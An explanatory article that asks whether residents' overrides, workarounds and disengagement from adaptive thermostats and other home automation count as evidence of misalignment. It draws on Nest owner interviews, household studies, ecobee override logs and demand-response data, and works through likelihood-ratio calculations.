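# Human overrides and disengagement as evidence of AI misalignment: what adaptive home automation shows

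## What an override is and why it might show misalignment

Adaptive home automation systems change heating, cooling, light or blinds by themselves, using sensors, prices or what they have learned about the residents. Residents often override them. For example, a thermostat might lower the heating from 70°F to 64°F (21°C to 18°C) at ten on a winter evening, and a resident who is still up might turn it back to 70°F. The override takes a couple of seconds, and the device records only the time, the old temperature and the new one.

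It is hard to tell whether such a line is evidence that the thermostat was pursuing the wrong goal. AI safety researchers call a system *misaligned* when it acts on a goal, or on a picture of what people want, that differs from what the people it serves want. A broken sensor or a stuck valve is a different kind of fault. The question matters beyond heating because programmers also correct AI coding agents, and some researchers already count those corrections as misalignment. Homes offer an older and simpler record of people correcting a system. The Nest, the first mass-market American thermostat with machine learning, went on sale in October 2011, and by the next year Yang and Newman were interviewing its owners for *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*.

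The resident's turn of the dial is an *intervention*, any act by which a person stops, replaces or undoes what a system is doing. It is specifically an *override*, because it replaces the system's current action with the person's own choice. An intervention becomes a *correction* when a person or software uses it as information about what the system should have done or should do next time. Software that learns in this way may try to estimate a *reward function*, a numerical description of how much a person values each outcome. *Deference* means that the software lets an intervention stand even when it estimates that the person would value another action's outcome more.

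Overriding is one way of *contesting* a system, or disputing what it does. People also complain, argue about it within the household, or find a *workaround*, a change in their own behaviour that gets the result they want from a system they cannot direct. For example, they might walk past a motion sensor every hour to keep the heating on. *Disengagement* means switching off an automatic feature, or ceasing to supervise it, while the device stays in use. Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule* describes how to set up one form of disengagement, in which the thermostat keeps its existing schedule but stops learning from new adjustments. *Abandonment* means removing the device or giving it up for good.

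### How an adaptive thermostat works

Every thermostat has a *setpoint*, the temperature that a person or a program has set it to reach or hold. It compares the setpoint with the air temperature at its own sensor and switches the equipment on or off to stay close. A programmable thermostat adds a schedule of setpoints for different times of day. An adaptive one can change the schedule, or depart from it, without anyone asking.

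A Nest thermostat adjusts the temperature partly by sensing whether anyone is home. The original Nest switched to an "away" temperature chosen by the user after about two hours without movement near the wall unit. The current model also uses the location of a resident's phone, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, and its owner can let the software change the schedule automatically, approve each suggested change, or turn the learning off.

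The original Nest took about a week to build a schedule from the residents' overrides and then kept revising it. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* explains that models with this feature at first add every adjustment to the schedule. After the initial learning, an adjustment affects the schedule only if the resident makes a similar one on more than one day. The software then checks whether the pattern fits every day, every weekday or the same day each week. In the terms above, it treats an early override as a correction by default and a late one as noise until someone repeats it. The resident who turned the heating up at ten may not have meant to change the schedule.

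### What can lie behind one override

Suppose the thermostat lowered the heating because its software prioritizes saving energy over a warm evening, while the resident has the opposite priority. The software's goal is wrong, and the override is a sign of misalignment. The override is also a sign of misalignment if the software aims for comfort but has wrongly learned that this household likes 64°F at night.

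Suppose instead that nobody had passed the motion sensor since eight. The software has the same goal as the resident, to save energy when the house is empty, but it has wrong information about whether the house is empty. This is a sensing error, not misalignment, and it may be very common. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) cites a true positive rate of only 33% for infrared motion sensors and a false positive rate of 3%. One of Yang and Newman's diarists was working at home and found the house at about 80°F because the thermostat had switched to away mode.

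A guest, a fever or a hot walk home can lead a person to override a thermostat for one evening even though its ordinary schedule is still right. Such an override is not evidence of misalignment, but it can cause misalignment if the thermostat treats a temporary change as a lasting one. A Nest owner told Yang and Newman about turning the temperature down for a visiting pregnant daughter, which the thermostat then recorded as a daily habit. Any later override of that new setting would have been a sign of misalignment caused by the first override.

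A resident may also override the thermostat to change a temperature that another resident wanted. Whether this shows misalignment depends on whom the system is meant to serve. If it is meant to serve both residents but has learned from only one, it is misaligned with the household. If the residents disagree and no setpoint would suit both, the override shows their disagreement and little about the thermostat.

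Some overrides are slips or experiments, and these don't count as evidence of misalignment either. One owner in the Nest interviews adjusted the device constantly in the first week because it was fun. A subtler mistake comes from what Kane and Sharma call the "valve theory", the belief that a higher setpoint heats a room faster, as opening a steam valve further once did. Someone who believes this may set the thermostat to 76°F when they want 70°F. They do want more heat, but a system that took 76°F as their preferred temperature would learn the wrong preference.

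The remaining aims are those set by a utility or a manufacturer. Many American utilities run demand response programmes, which cut electricity use at peak times, often by changing customers' thermostat setpoints. One of them, Rush Hour Rewards, typically shifts the temperature by up to 4°F for three to four hours, according to Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features*. The thermostat does exactly what the utility intends, but the resident may want something else. That counts as misalignment with the resident, unless the resident knowingly accepted the scheme and still prefers it overall.

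People can disagree about whether they did. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that on a hot Tuesday in August 2022, the Colorado utility Xcel locked 22,000 enrolled customers out of their thermostats for hours. An Xcel vice president pointed out that the programme was voluntary and paid $100 on enrolment and $25 a year. One customer, stuck at 78 or 79°F, did not know that a lockout was possible. The lockout was the first in the programme's six years, and most schemes let customers override adjustments. Renew Home's *All about Energy Shift*, for instance, tells Nest users that they can override any adjustment by changing the temperature.

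Asking people for their reasons helps somewhat. Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, sent short phone surveys to the adults in 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado, some at random times and some just after a thermostat change. Of the 220 answers that gave a reason, 118 mentioned immediate thermal discomfort (such as "Too cold"), and 47% included another reason. Nineteen mentioned another person (such as "Wife"), and in 14 the researchers could not work out the motive. The answers also covered fans, windows, blinds and clothing, so they are not a tally of reasons for overriding a thermostat. An answer like "Too cold" also doesn't show whether the system had the wrong goal, its sensor missed the cold, or the utility had reduced heating during peak demand.

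### Diagnosis, non-compliance or ordinary use

Researchers who study overrides tend to bring one of three readings to them, and the readings lead to different expectations.

On one view, an override shows that the system made an error. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, reviewed 541 studies of how residents deal with heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). They object to treating user control as a mere disturbance and call it "a diagnostic channel through which discrepancies become visible". But researchers in different fields may interpret the same override differently. A control engineer may see a prediction error, a comfort researcher discomfort, and a specialist in human-computer interaction someone correcting automation they don't understand. A household researcher may see competing schedules, and a researcher on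 energy poverty may see a family trying to keep its bill down. Several of these explanations can be true at once. Event logs record what changed and when, but to tell the explanations apart, Korus-Du and colleagues also want data on the indoor conditions at the time, the building's response, the system's reason for acting, the household's circumstances and the residents' own accounts. They note that few studies combine such records.

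*CityLearn v2* (2024) applies a simpler version of this idea in software. It groups occupants by their preferred setpoints, then predicts how likely each group is to override and by how many degrees. A designer could use such a model to choose the controller that provokes the fewest overrides. But the number of overrides is a flawed target, because it can also be reduced by blocking them, as Xcel's lockout did when it brought the count to zero. If overrides do indicate misalignment, they should fall when someone fixes the system's goal or sensing, not only when overriding becomes harder.

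Economists and utilities more often treat overrides as non-compliance. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) write that engineering estimates of energy savings "assume a perfectly compliant subject", and they attribute the missing savings to user behaviour. Overrides matter to utilities because programmes that fall short of a promised reduction can face penalties. Kane and Sharma report a Massachusetts pilot in which up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, and 10% of a three-hour one.

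*Your Thermostat Could Be Costing You More Than You Think* (UVA Research News, 2026) gives a recent version of the argument. It describes work by Saed Alizamir of the University of Virginia and colleagues on records from ecobee, a maker of smart thermostats. Some customers override their energy-saving programme with a "hold" button, forget to cancel the hold, and use more energy as a result. Alizamir suggests remedies such as a reminder or an automatic return to the programme after a certain time.

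The length of an override is poor evidence of how strongly a resident meant it. Someone who presses "hold" for one warm evening and leaves it on for three weeks doesn't necessarily want 70°F at four every morning. But compliance makes sense only relative to a goal, and the goal here is a lower bill or a lighter load on the grid, which the resident may rank below warmth. Non-compliance that residents would themselves regret should leave them worse off by their own standards, and energy data alone cannot show that.

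An override may simply be ordinary use of a thermostat, or a result of sharing one. Sintov, White and Walpole (2019), in *Thermostat wars?*, collected 1,568 diary observations from 112 people about household interactions over temperature, and sorted them into conflicts, compromises and agreements. Someone was more likely to adjust the thermostat on days with an agreement or a compromise, so an adjustment can reflect a decision between two people and have little to do with the automation. Disagreement can also lead to adjustments, as in a shared room in *Genie* (2016), a study of office thermostats, where two occupants with conflicting needs changed the settings several times a day.

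People who live alone still adjust their thermostats by hand. In the single-person homes that Kane and Sharma analysed, over half of the manual changes replaced a setting that the same person had made earlier, so they did not undo the automation. The timing and size of changes looked nearly the same in the full set of about 27,000 homes. If ordinary use explains most overrides, people should keep making them at a fairly steady rate however well the automation works.

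### How much an override should change the estimate

How strongly an override suggests misalignment depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the override is if the system is misaligned than if it is not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that residents override a misaligned thermostat on 40% of days and a well-aligned one on 15% of days. The likelihood ratio of an override day is then 40/15, or about 2.7.

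Multiplying the odds of misalignment by the ratio gives the new odds after an override day. A chance of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, so one override day raises the odds to 0.111 × 2.67 = 0.296, which is a chance of about 23%. Each day without an override multiplies the odds by 60/85, or 0.71, because such days are somewhat more common with a well-aligned thermostat. Ten days with overrides on four of them multiply the odds by about 6.3. Starting from 10%, that brings the chance of misalignment to about 41%, so the thermostat is still more likely than not to be well aligned.

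Even the 41% figure assumes that the days are independent, so that once we know whether the thermostat is misaligned, an override on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday more likely. If a guest stays from Monday to Thursday and causes an override each day, that assumption fails, and the four overrides are only slightly stronger evidence than one. This is a weakness in any rule, including Google's, that treats repetition over several days as a sign of a real preference. A lack of overrides can also be misleading. Nobody could override the thermostat during Xcel's lockout, so the absence of overrides had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and was not evidence for or against misalignment.

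The result depends most on how often people override a thermostat that is serving them well. The table varies only that rate and keeps the other invented numbers the same.

| Override days with a well-aligned thermostat | Chance of misalignment after one override day | Chance after four override days in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 97% |
| 15% | 23% | 41% |
| 30% | 13% | 12% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% |

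Real thermostats may well sit towards the bottom of the table. Kane and Sharma found an average of 0.9 manual changes a day in single-person homes. Half or more of these replaced the resident's own earlier setting, which leaves at most 0.45 a day as possible evidence against the automation. If those fell at random, up to 36% of days would contain at least one. This rough figure mixes good thermostats with bad ones. But if well-aligned thermostats came anywhere near it, a misaligned one would have to provoke overrides on far more than 40% of days before a single override was much evidence of misalignment. A better baseline would come from the same household, during a period when it ran a plain schedule that the residents had written.

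## Interviews and diaries from homes with learning devices

Residents can often explain why they turned the heating up, which a log of setpoints cannot show. Yang and Newman collected such explanations between February and September 2012 from 23 people in 19 American households that had bought a Nest thermostat. They conducted nearly all the interviews by phone, and the interviews lasted 45 minutes on average. In ten households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they felt about it. Once a week, the diarists uploaded screenshots of the schedule the software had built, so the researchers could compare some of what people told them with what the device had stored.

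These households were atypical. The Nest cost $249 when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of one, 18 were men, and nine developed or designed software for a living. The researchers found some of them by contacting people who had posted publicly about their Nest, which probably favoured those with strong opinions, good or bad. The diaries also lean towards early use, since eight of the ten diarists had owned the device for less than three weeks when they began. The ten households sent 187 entries in all, but one sent 37 and another four.

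### Why the owners intervened

The man whose Nest treated his pregnant daughter's visit as a daily routine was a software designer in California. In February 2012 he was content with the thermostat and thought it had learned his preferred temperatures well. By August he was thinking of uninstalling it. He felt he had lost control of it: "I can't train it to make different assumptions." He blamed its reliance on the time of day, because "we don't live by the clock". At some point it had also got stuck in away mode. His household therefore had both a wrongly learned preference and what looks like a sensing fault, and a count of overrides alone would not have distinguished between them.

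An interaction designer in Michigan had nearly the opposite complaint and called the Nest "arrogant". After setting it to 75°F in the evening, the designer wanted it to stay there for the rest of the night. The Nest may simply have been following its schedule, since on many thermostats the next scheduled entry ends a manual change. Still, this is a fairly clear sign of misalignment, because the device did not keep to a plain instruction and the designer mentioned no other cause, such as a guest or a faulty sensor.

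In California the software kept an override for too long, and in Michigan it dropped one too soon. Both owners had only changed the temperature, which doesn't show how long the change should last. Yang and Newman propose exception flagging, which lets residents mark a change that the software should not learn. That would have helped in California but probably not in Michigan.

The diarist who found his home at about 80°F while he was working there was a software developer in Arizona who lived alone. He set the temperature back to 73°F and switched off Auto-Away, the Nest's automatic away mode. He wasn't sure that this would solve the problem, so he still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours. A week later he found that the air conditioner had run all day while he was out, and he regretted switching Auto-Away off. He left it off anyway because he suspected that it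 would go wrong again.

He cared about saving energy in an empty house, so he missed the feature, but he no longer trusted its sensor. A log of this episode would show only one override and one disabled feature, with no later change to that feature. Someone reading it could easily conclude that he was happy with the new arrangement or had never cared about saving energy.

For the first couple of weeks, an optometrist in Texas found that his thermostat's Auto-Away feature came on while he and his wife were at home, and they pressed the thermostat to show that they were still there. Later it didn't come on as often as he wanted. "I think we may have done that too much," he said, suspecting that their corrections had taught the software to stop using the feature. Months later he decided instead that the thermostat was poorly placed to detect movement.

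Nobody tested whether a run of honest corrections had made the system less useful to the people who gave them, or whether the corrections had done no harm and the problem was the sensor's view of the room. The optometrist knew why he had pressed the thermostat, but he could only guess how that had affected the software. This limits how much an owner's account can help diagnose a device, even when the owner is observant and has no reason to mislead.

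### How well the learning worked

Yang and Newman write that more than half of their participants thought the Nest remembered their settings "well enough", but they name only nine people, out of 23, who thought so. They name eight others who found that the learning did not work well, and they place the remaining six in neither group. Each list includes one couple, so the split by household is nearly even, at eight to seven. The sample is too small and unusual to give a rate for Nest owners in general.

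Many of the nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures, while people who adjusted the temperature to suit changing situations tended to have more problems. An irregular household will override even a good schedule more often, and it also gives the software worse data to learn from. A high override count in such a home could therefore mean an unpredictable week, a badly learned schedule or both.

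Several owners had expected the software to average their adjustments sensibly, but it seemed to memorise each one. One described his schedule as "probably more crazy and detailed" than it needed to be. Another deleted the small changes from his. A second interaction designer in Michigan got his first learned schedule after three days and rewrote it three days later. He complained in his diary that the instructions did not explain how the device made decisions and "basically ask for trust, (perhaps before trust is earned)".

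Most of these disappointed owners left the learning on as long as it made no drastic changes to the schedules they had corrected by hand. A manufacturer that counted disabled features to measure dissatisfaction would have missed nearly all of these owners.

### Workarounds

The owners who kept the learning on often changed their own behaviour to suit it. A software designer in Minnesota adjusted his Nest for fun in the first week and found the resulting schedule "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day so that the software would have less to learn.

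Later, to tidy up, he deleted the temporary changes that the Nest had stored, and it then stopped learning from him altogether. He entered the whole schedule by hand and thought the failure was "probably my fault", but he never found out what had happened. When Auto-Away failed for several days in the hottest week, the Michigan owner who had called the Nest arrogant set a schedule that kept the cooling off during the day. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away failed to come on at least once while the occupants were out.

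Workarounds like these change what an override count means. In the Minnesota household, the first week's changes were partly play. The three changes a day in the second week reflected a deliberate limit, and the owner may have put up with some discomfort to stay within it. Software that compared the two weeks would record fewer overrides and might count the drop as an improvement in its schedule. The Arizona developer's hourly walks past the sensor would register as ordinary movement about the house.

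People also return to manual control for reasons unrelated to the system's goals. For *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 people who owned at least four smart home devices and interviewed eight of them. Owners with many devices tended to run them from one central app or voice assistant, but went back to a device's own app or physical controls when the central one lacked a setting or stopped working. One man used the app from Hue, a lighting brand, because it has a button that makes a bulb blink so that he can tell which one he is controlling, and Google's app had no such button. Another participant's record might show a routine abandoned for a wall switch only because the connection was lost.

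Interviews of this kind can establish that a cause of overrides exists, since one well-described case, such as the pregnant daughter's visit, is enough. They cannot provide the two override rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. To estimate those rates, researchers would have to ask a representative group of residents for their reasons soon after each override, and also question them on days when they left the thermostat alone.

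### What the owners noticed a year later

The first interviews took place when most owners were still paying attention to the Nest. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) reports follow-up interviews with 15 people from nine of the original households. These took place in August and September 2013, when the participants had lived with a Nest for 12 to 21 months. Before each interview, the participants sent in new screenshots of their schedule and of the Energy History, a record of when the heating and cooling had run.

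In the early months, many owners had enjoyed supervising the Nest. A Texan who had set his thermostat to 75°F one Wednesday found that the software had copied the change to the other four weekdays, and he got used to checking for such additions. By the second interviews, many participants could not remember when they had last looked at the schedule, and some had stopped checking at least six months before. Only two said outright that they still paid attention to the Nest to save energy. Most touched it only to change the temperature directly. "We just use it as a regular thermostat," said an aerial photographer in Michigan. He also said he had faith in it, partly because it was fancy and lit up when he put his hand near it.

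Five people from four of the nine households discovered, while looking at their records for the interview, that their thermostats were not doing what they had believed. One was the Arizona developer who had given up on Auto-Away. He now pressed "Away" himself when he left for the weekend, and the temperature stored for that mode was 80°F. His normal daytime setting for an empty house was 85°F, so pressing the button made the air conditioner work harder while nobody was home. He thought the 80°F setting had probably been there since he installed the device.

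The Texas optometrist, who had spent months trying to get Auto-Away to work properly, had come to trust it and rarely looked at the records. One Friday he checked on his phone that the thermostat was in away mode and assumed it would stay there. The Energy History showed that the thermostat had cooled the empty house over the weekend. A couple in California had two Nests, and the wife believed that they sensed when the family was home and adjusted to what everyone liked. One thermostat had no schedule, although its learning was switched on, and neither spouse had noticed.

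No resident had overridden any of these mistakes, and Yang and colleagues point out that the participants would not have seen them without the interviews. In two of the three cases the house was empty, so nobody was there to feel too hot or too cold. Overrides are likely to catch errors that cause discomfort but miss those that only cost money. A system that wasted energy in empty rooms could go a year without being overridden, so a lack of overrides is weak evidence of alignment once people have stopped checking.

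Discomfort doesn't always lead to an override either. For comparison, Yang and colleagues had 16 people with conventional thermostats keep diaries in late 2011. One woman usually turned the heating up from 64°F to 70°F when she got home in winter. She once forgot, and realised only after her husband had come home two days running and remarked that it was rather cold. She concluded in her diary that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they think. If a household can leave a 6°F error uncorrected for two days, a learning thermostat could be several degrees out without anyone correcting it.

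The follow-up probably gives too favourable a picture of how people settle into using a Nest. Ten of the 19 original households did not take part, and owners who had stopped using the device would have had less reason to agree to another interview. The interviews also relied on memory. Screenshots showed participants' settings, but some participants had to recall, after a year or more, why they had chosen them. Asked why his away temperature was 80°F, the Arizona developer began, "Oh, I have no idea."

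### When residents overrule each other

In the Nest interviews, one person usually spoke for the household, nearly always the one who had bought the device. The interviews mention other family members mostly as a source of bad data. A professor in Colorado entered his schedule by hand because he did not want the software to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low and forgot to adjust it before going out. The researchers did not interview his family. His relatives might have considered a Nest that followed only his schedule misaligned, as he would have considered one that learned from everyone.

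*We Just Use What They Give Us* combines an online survey with hour-long interviews. It calls people who introduce new functions to a smart home "pilot users" and those who live with the results "passenger users". It found that this division is common in shared homes, and that the devices reflect the pilots' values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit them into daily life. Sometimes the software also prevents passengers from changing what pilots set up. In slides for a talk on *Control in Context*, a participant says that his wife cannot change a routine once he has added it in a particular app. She can contest such a routine only by working around it, overriding the device by hand or complaining to him.

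For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Taiwanese families for about three hours each and interviewed parents and children separately, 46 people in all. Most of the devices ran on timers or fixed settings and did not learn, so the interviews are evidence about residents more than about adaptive software. They still show what a learning system in such a home would have had to learn from.

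In one family the husband, an engineer, capped the water heater at 42°C because he saw no sense in heating water further only to mix it with cold. In winter his wife raised it to 50°C. He found his shower too hot and turned it back down, and she would discover the change after she had undressed. She said she eventually "gave in" and got used to adjusting the heater herself before each shower. A log of that heater would show two values alternating with some regularity. Software could easily learn the pattern and predict the next change well, but it could not detect from the log that the wife thought her wishes had not been respected.

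Bedroom air conditioning caused a different problem. Ten of the fathers had set up automatic schedules for their children's rooms. The same engineer had set one for his daughter, but she fell asleep at different times each night, so his wife waited until the girl was asleep and then started the automatic shut-off by hand. When she forgot, he noticed in the morning that the air conditioner was still running and sent her a reminder. In another family the child woke and began to cry within five minutes of the shut-off, and the mother adjusted the air conditioning around the times when the girl woke. Here one parent chose the rule and the other dealt with its exceptions. A count of manual changes would make the mother appear to be disrupting the automation, although her changes made it fit the child.

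Someone who uses a manual switch may also have no opinion of the automation. In one household, a grandmother preferred physical switches and turned the air conditioner off at the unit when she visited. The schedule could then no longer turn it on, and the family sometimes realised this only when the room got hot. She had disabled an automatic feature, probably without meaning to.

Other disagreements left no trace on the device. One mother kept the air conditioning at 27°C because she had seen experts recommend it on television. She thought her children might still be hot, and they went to sit in their father's room, which he kept at about 22°C. Because the children worked around the setting by moving to another room, the air conditioner set to 27°C would have recorded a stable temperature and no attempts to change it.

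Some numerical evidence supports the idea that arguments can reduce overrides. Sintov and colleagues found that people adjusted the thermostat less on days when a disagreement over temperature went unresolved, the reverse of what they had predicted. Their model implies that the odds of an adjustment on such a day were about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been, after allowing for whether anyone in the home was uncomfortable. The estimate rests on only 31 reported conflicts, with one person reporting for each household, and most of the thermostats followed a programme that someone had entered. But it fits the Taiwanese interviews, and it suggests that a day without adjustments may still have included an argument that somebody lost.

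Residents may leave a setting alone because of a household rule that everyone accepts. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, ran a month-long study in seven homes and found that household norms sometimes removed the need for technical limits on who could control which devices. A resident who never overrides the system may be content, resigned or polite, and only that resident knows which. Korus-Du and colleagues add that smart controls can favour the account holder and hide the compromises a household has made. Interviewing only the account holder is therefore a poor way to find out whether a system is aligned with the household.

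### What people expected of homes that do not exist yet

All of these people had lived with the devices they were reacting to. In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) instead asked people about imagined homes that would act on their own much more than a Nest does. They ran two discussion groups with 32 people: 20 university staff, recruited with free pizza, and 12 visitors to a technology festival. The method borrows from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who deliberately disturbed everyday situations to get people to put into words what they normally take for granted. Each group saw a rosy and then a bleak version of life in the automated home of a man called Donald. In the bleak version, windows opened for no reason he could see, lights went off while he was using them, and the house sent his car away for recycling to cut his carbon footprint.

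The participants liked the general idea at first and dismissed many of the problems as technical faults that somebody would eventually fix. They became more critical when they thought about their own homes. They wanted to know what such a system was doing, why, and on whose behalf, but they did not ask to understand its inner workings. One pointed out that few people know what goes on in a gas boiler. If the house ordered a spare part for the washing machine, for example, they would want to know whether the supplier was chosen in the owner's interest or the manufacturer's. This concern is close to the definition of misalignment used here, though the participants did not use the word.

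People also objected to actions whose purpose was clear. Opening a window on a hot day makes sense, but they did not want it to happen when they were out, when traffic noise would drown out something they were listening to, or when there were large bees about. A better explanation from the system would not prevent an override in these cases, because the resident would understand the action and still reject it.

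These are opinions about invented scenarios, which supplied many of the problems people discussed. Nilsson and colleagues answer the worry about sample size by arguing that such expectations are common knowledge among competent adults. That is plausible for a broad wish, such as wanting a system to act in one's own interest, but much less convincing as a guide to how often people would intervene or how soon they would stop checking. The early Nest owners also expected to supervise their thermostats, and most of those interviewed again had largely stopped within two years.

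One participant said that the most important thing on a machine is the off button. Another replied that nobody would want a car's off switch to work at 70 miles an hour, and a third suggested a "sliding scale" of how smart a machine should be at a given moment. The Arizona developer had a similar problem with Auto-Away. He didn't want to leave it on and risk another hot afternoon at his desk, but he also didn't want to turn it off and cool an empty house.

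## Override records from thermostats, lights and blinds

Measuring how often people override a device requires device records, although interviews can explain why they do it. Much of the evidence comes from Donate Your Data, a scheme in which ecobee thermostat owners agree to share anonymised records. ecobee's *Scaling the Science of Comfort* reports over 200,000 participants. Several of the override rates below come from this source, so they are less independent than they look.

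### What a thermostat records

An ecobee thermostat produces a line of data every five minutes. According to Kane and Sharma, each line includes the time, the heating and cooling setpoints, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, how long the equipment ran and whether a motion sensor detected anyone. It also includes the source of the current setpoint, which may be the schedule, an automatic feature such as Smart Away, a demand response event or a manual change. A manual change can last two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled entry or indefinitely.

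The record gives no reason for a change beyond the label "manual". It also doesn't identify who made the change, so a parent, a child and a guest all look the same. Even the recorded setpoint can briefly be one that nobody chose. If someone raises it from 70°F to 74°F halfway through a five-minute interval, the record stores the average, 72°F.

Information about who was home is weaker still. In *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*, Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022) left it out of their analysis because some owners had not shared it and motion sensors often misjudge whether a house is empty.

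Some owners give their thermostat schedules names that hint at their purposes. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,263 Californian thermostats from 2017 to 2025 and found 514 names besides the factory's Home, Sleep and Away, including "yoga", "puppy" and "peak cost". The names helped predict setpoints and running times even after the researchers controlled for weather and household type. But the three factory names covered 94.3% of the recorded hours, so most of the time there is no such hint.

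Nearly two-thirds of these households used only the factory schedules, with little difference in temperature between them. Their setpoints did not drift over the nine years, or change visibly in 2020, when the pandemic led many people to spend their days at home. Méndez and colleagues think that these residents set the thermostat up once and never went back to it. If so, a resident who overrides it may be rejecting a schedule that neither they nor any learning software had revised for years. The override would then show a poor default rather than a wrongly learned preference.

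### Manual changes on ordinary days

The earlier rough baseline of 0.9 manual changes a day comes from about 1,400 single-person homes. Kane and Sharma included only homes with at least ten recorded manual changes, which excludes people who never touch the thermostat and so raises the average. The effect is probably small, because their chart of these changes covers 1,401 of the 1,410 single-person homes.

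The direction of the changes is more surprising. About 57% in the heating season and 58% in the cooling season increased energy use, so more than two in five reduced it. If thermostats were sacrificing too much comfort to save energy, people should mostly have made changes that restored comfort. The nearly even split suggests that many manual changes are routine, such as turning the heating down at bedtime or before going out.

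The direction of a manual change can also settle some questions about its timing. On weekdays, manual changes peaked in mid-morning and again in the evening. Kane and Sharma suggest that the morning peak may have come from people turning the system down as they left early, or from people staying home who did not want the away setting. In winter, the logged setpoint would fall in the first case and rise in the second.

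About a quarter of the manual changes in single-person homes came within ten minutes of the previous setpoint change, when the room would hardly have begun to warm or cool. Those people were probably reacting to seeing the new setpoint or hearing the equipment, rather than to the temperature. Changes peaked again at 15 to 20 minutes and then tailed off. Bigger changes came sooner. Half of the people who wanted 2°F more heating had acted within 28 minutes, and half of those who wanted 8°F more had acted within 15 minutes.

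These sizes measure how far people moved the setpoint, which may overstate how uncomfortable believers in the valve theory were.

### Which days belong in the count

An override rate depends on which days are counted. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 home-days (one home observed for one day) include an override, a rate of 15%. Suppose also that someone was home on only 400 of those days, and that people made all the overrides while at home. Because nobody was there to object on the other 600 days, the rate that reflects how residents respond to the system is 150 out of 400, or 37.5%.

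The choice between these two rates can change the conclusion. In the earlier worked example, people overrode a well-aligned thermostat on 15% of days and a misaligned one on 40%, which gave a likelihood ratio of 2.7. If the first home was empty on six days out of ten and the second was always occupied, the rates per occupied day would be 37.5% and 40%. Nearly all of the apparent difference between the thermostats would then come from how often people were home. The likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.07, and an override would raise a 10% chance of misalignment only to 10.6%.

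Correcting for this requires a measure of occupancy, which also has errors. If the motion sensor missed the residents on 100 of the 400 occupied days, but always detected them when they walked up to change the setpoint, the measured rate would be 150 out of 300, or 50%. Phones add another complication, because a resident can use one to override a thermostat from the office.

Kane and Sharma saw few manual changes after Smart Away and the other motion-based features acted. They suggest that users may trust these features more, but concede that the features may have acted rarely, which would also produce few changes. A researcher could check by dividing the number of overrides of each feature by the number of times it acted while someone was home.

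### Demand response events

Demand response makes counting easier, because each event gives a household one occasion, at a known time, on which to override or not.

In *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021) analysed 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. A typical event began at about three in the afternoon and lasted three hours. Tomat and colleagues examined 1,509 summer events on 990 thermostats from a largely Canadian pool. A third study of ecobee data, *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, sorted users into those who rarely override and those who often do.

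*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a 17-month experiment run with a Canadian utility. In one programme, the utility controlled electric baseboard heaters, water heaters and car chargers in 177 households, which could opt out by pressing a button in an app.

| Study | What counts as an override | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarran and colleagues | User overrides the event | 12.9% of events |
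| *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* | User overrides the event | 35% of events |
| Tomat and colleagues | Thermostat does not return to its schedule after the event | 38.5% of events |
| Bailey and colleagues | User opts a device out of the event | 4%, counting each device in each event |

The first three rates describe the same brand of thermostat but differ threefold, at least partly because the studies define overrides differently. Tomat and colleagues counted an event as adjusted even if the household had set a manual hold beforehand and then let the event run its full course. On the five dates with the most homes taking part, these holds made up most of the adjusted events. Residents cut short only about 13% of adjusted events, which, if read literally, is roughly 4% of all events on those dates. Tomat and colleagues liken their 13% to Sarran's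 rate, but Sarran's is a share of all events, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Tomat and colleagues treat a hold set before an event as preparation for it, since users knew about events a day ahead. Some residents probably did cool the house in advance, but a hold that someone had set for another reason or forgotten to cancel would look the same. To test this interpretation, we would need to check how often the same thermostats were on hold at half past two on days without an event.

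They also conclude that rising indoor temperature was not a main cause of adjustments, because homes warmed by about 0.6°C in the first three hours of adjusted events and 0.7°C in unadjusted ones. This is weak evidence, because most of the adjusted group had set a hold before the event and did not interrupt it. Those who did interrupt it had turned the cooling back up, which would itself have limited the warming.

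A household's behavior on other days seems to be a better guide. Sarran and colleagues found that the override rate depended particularly on how often occupants normally changed the setpoint, and also on outdoor temperature, event length and earlier experience of such events. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 enrolled American households, also lists earlier overrides among the influences. An override from someone who often adjusts the thermostat is therefore weaker evidence against the utility's setting than one from someone who rarely does.

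### Who stays in the sample, and who presses the button

People in these studies have usually volunteered both to share their data and to join a demand response scheme. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) found that 13.6% of 112,983 ecobee households had joined eco+, the feature through which users can enrol in demand response. Those who join probably tolerate warm afternoons better than those who don't. Households that stop using the device disappear from the data.

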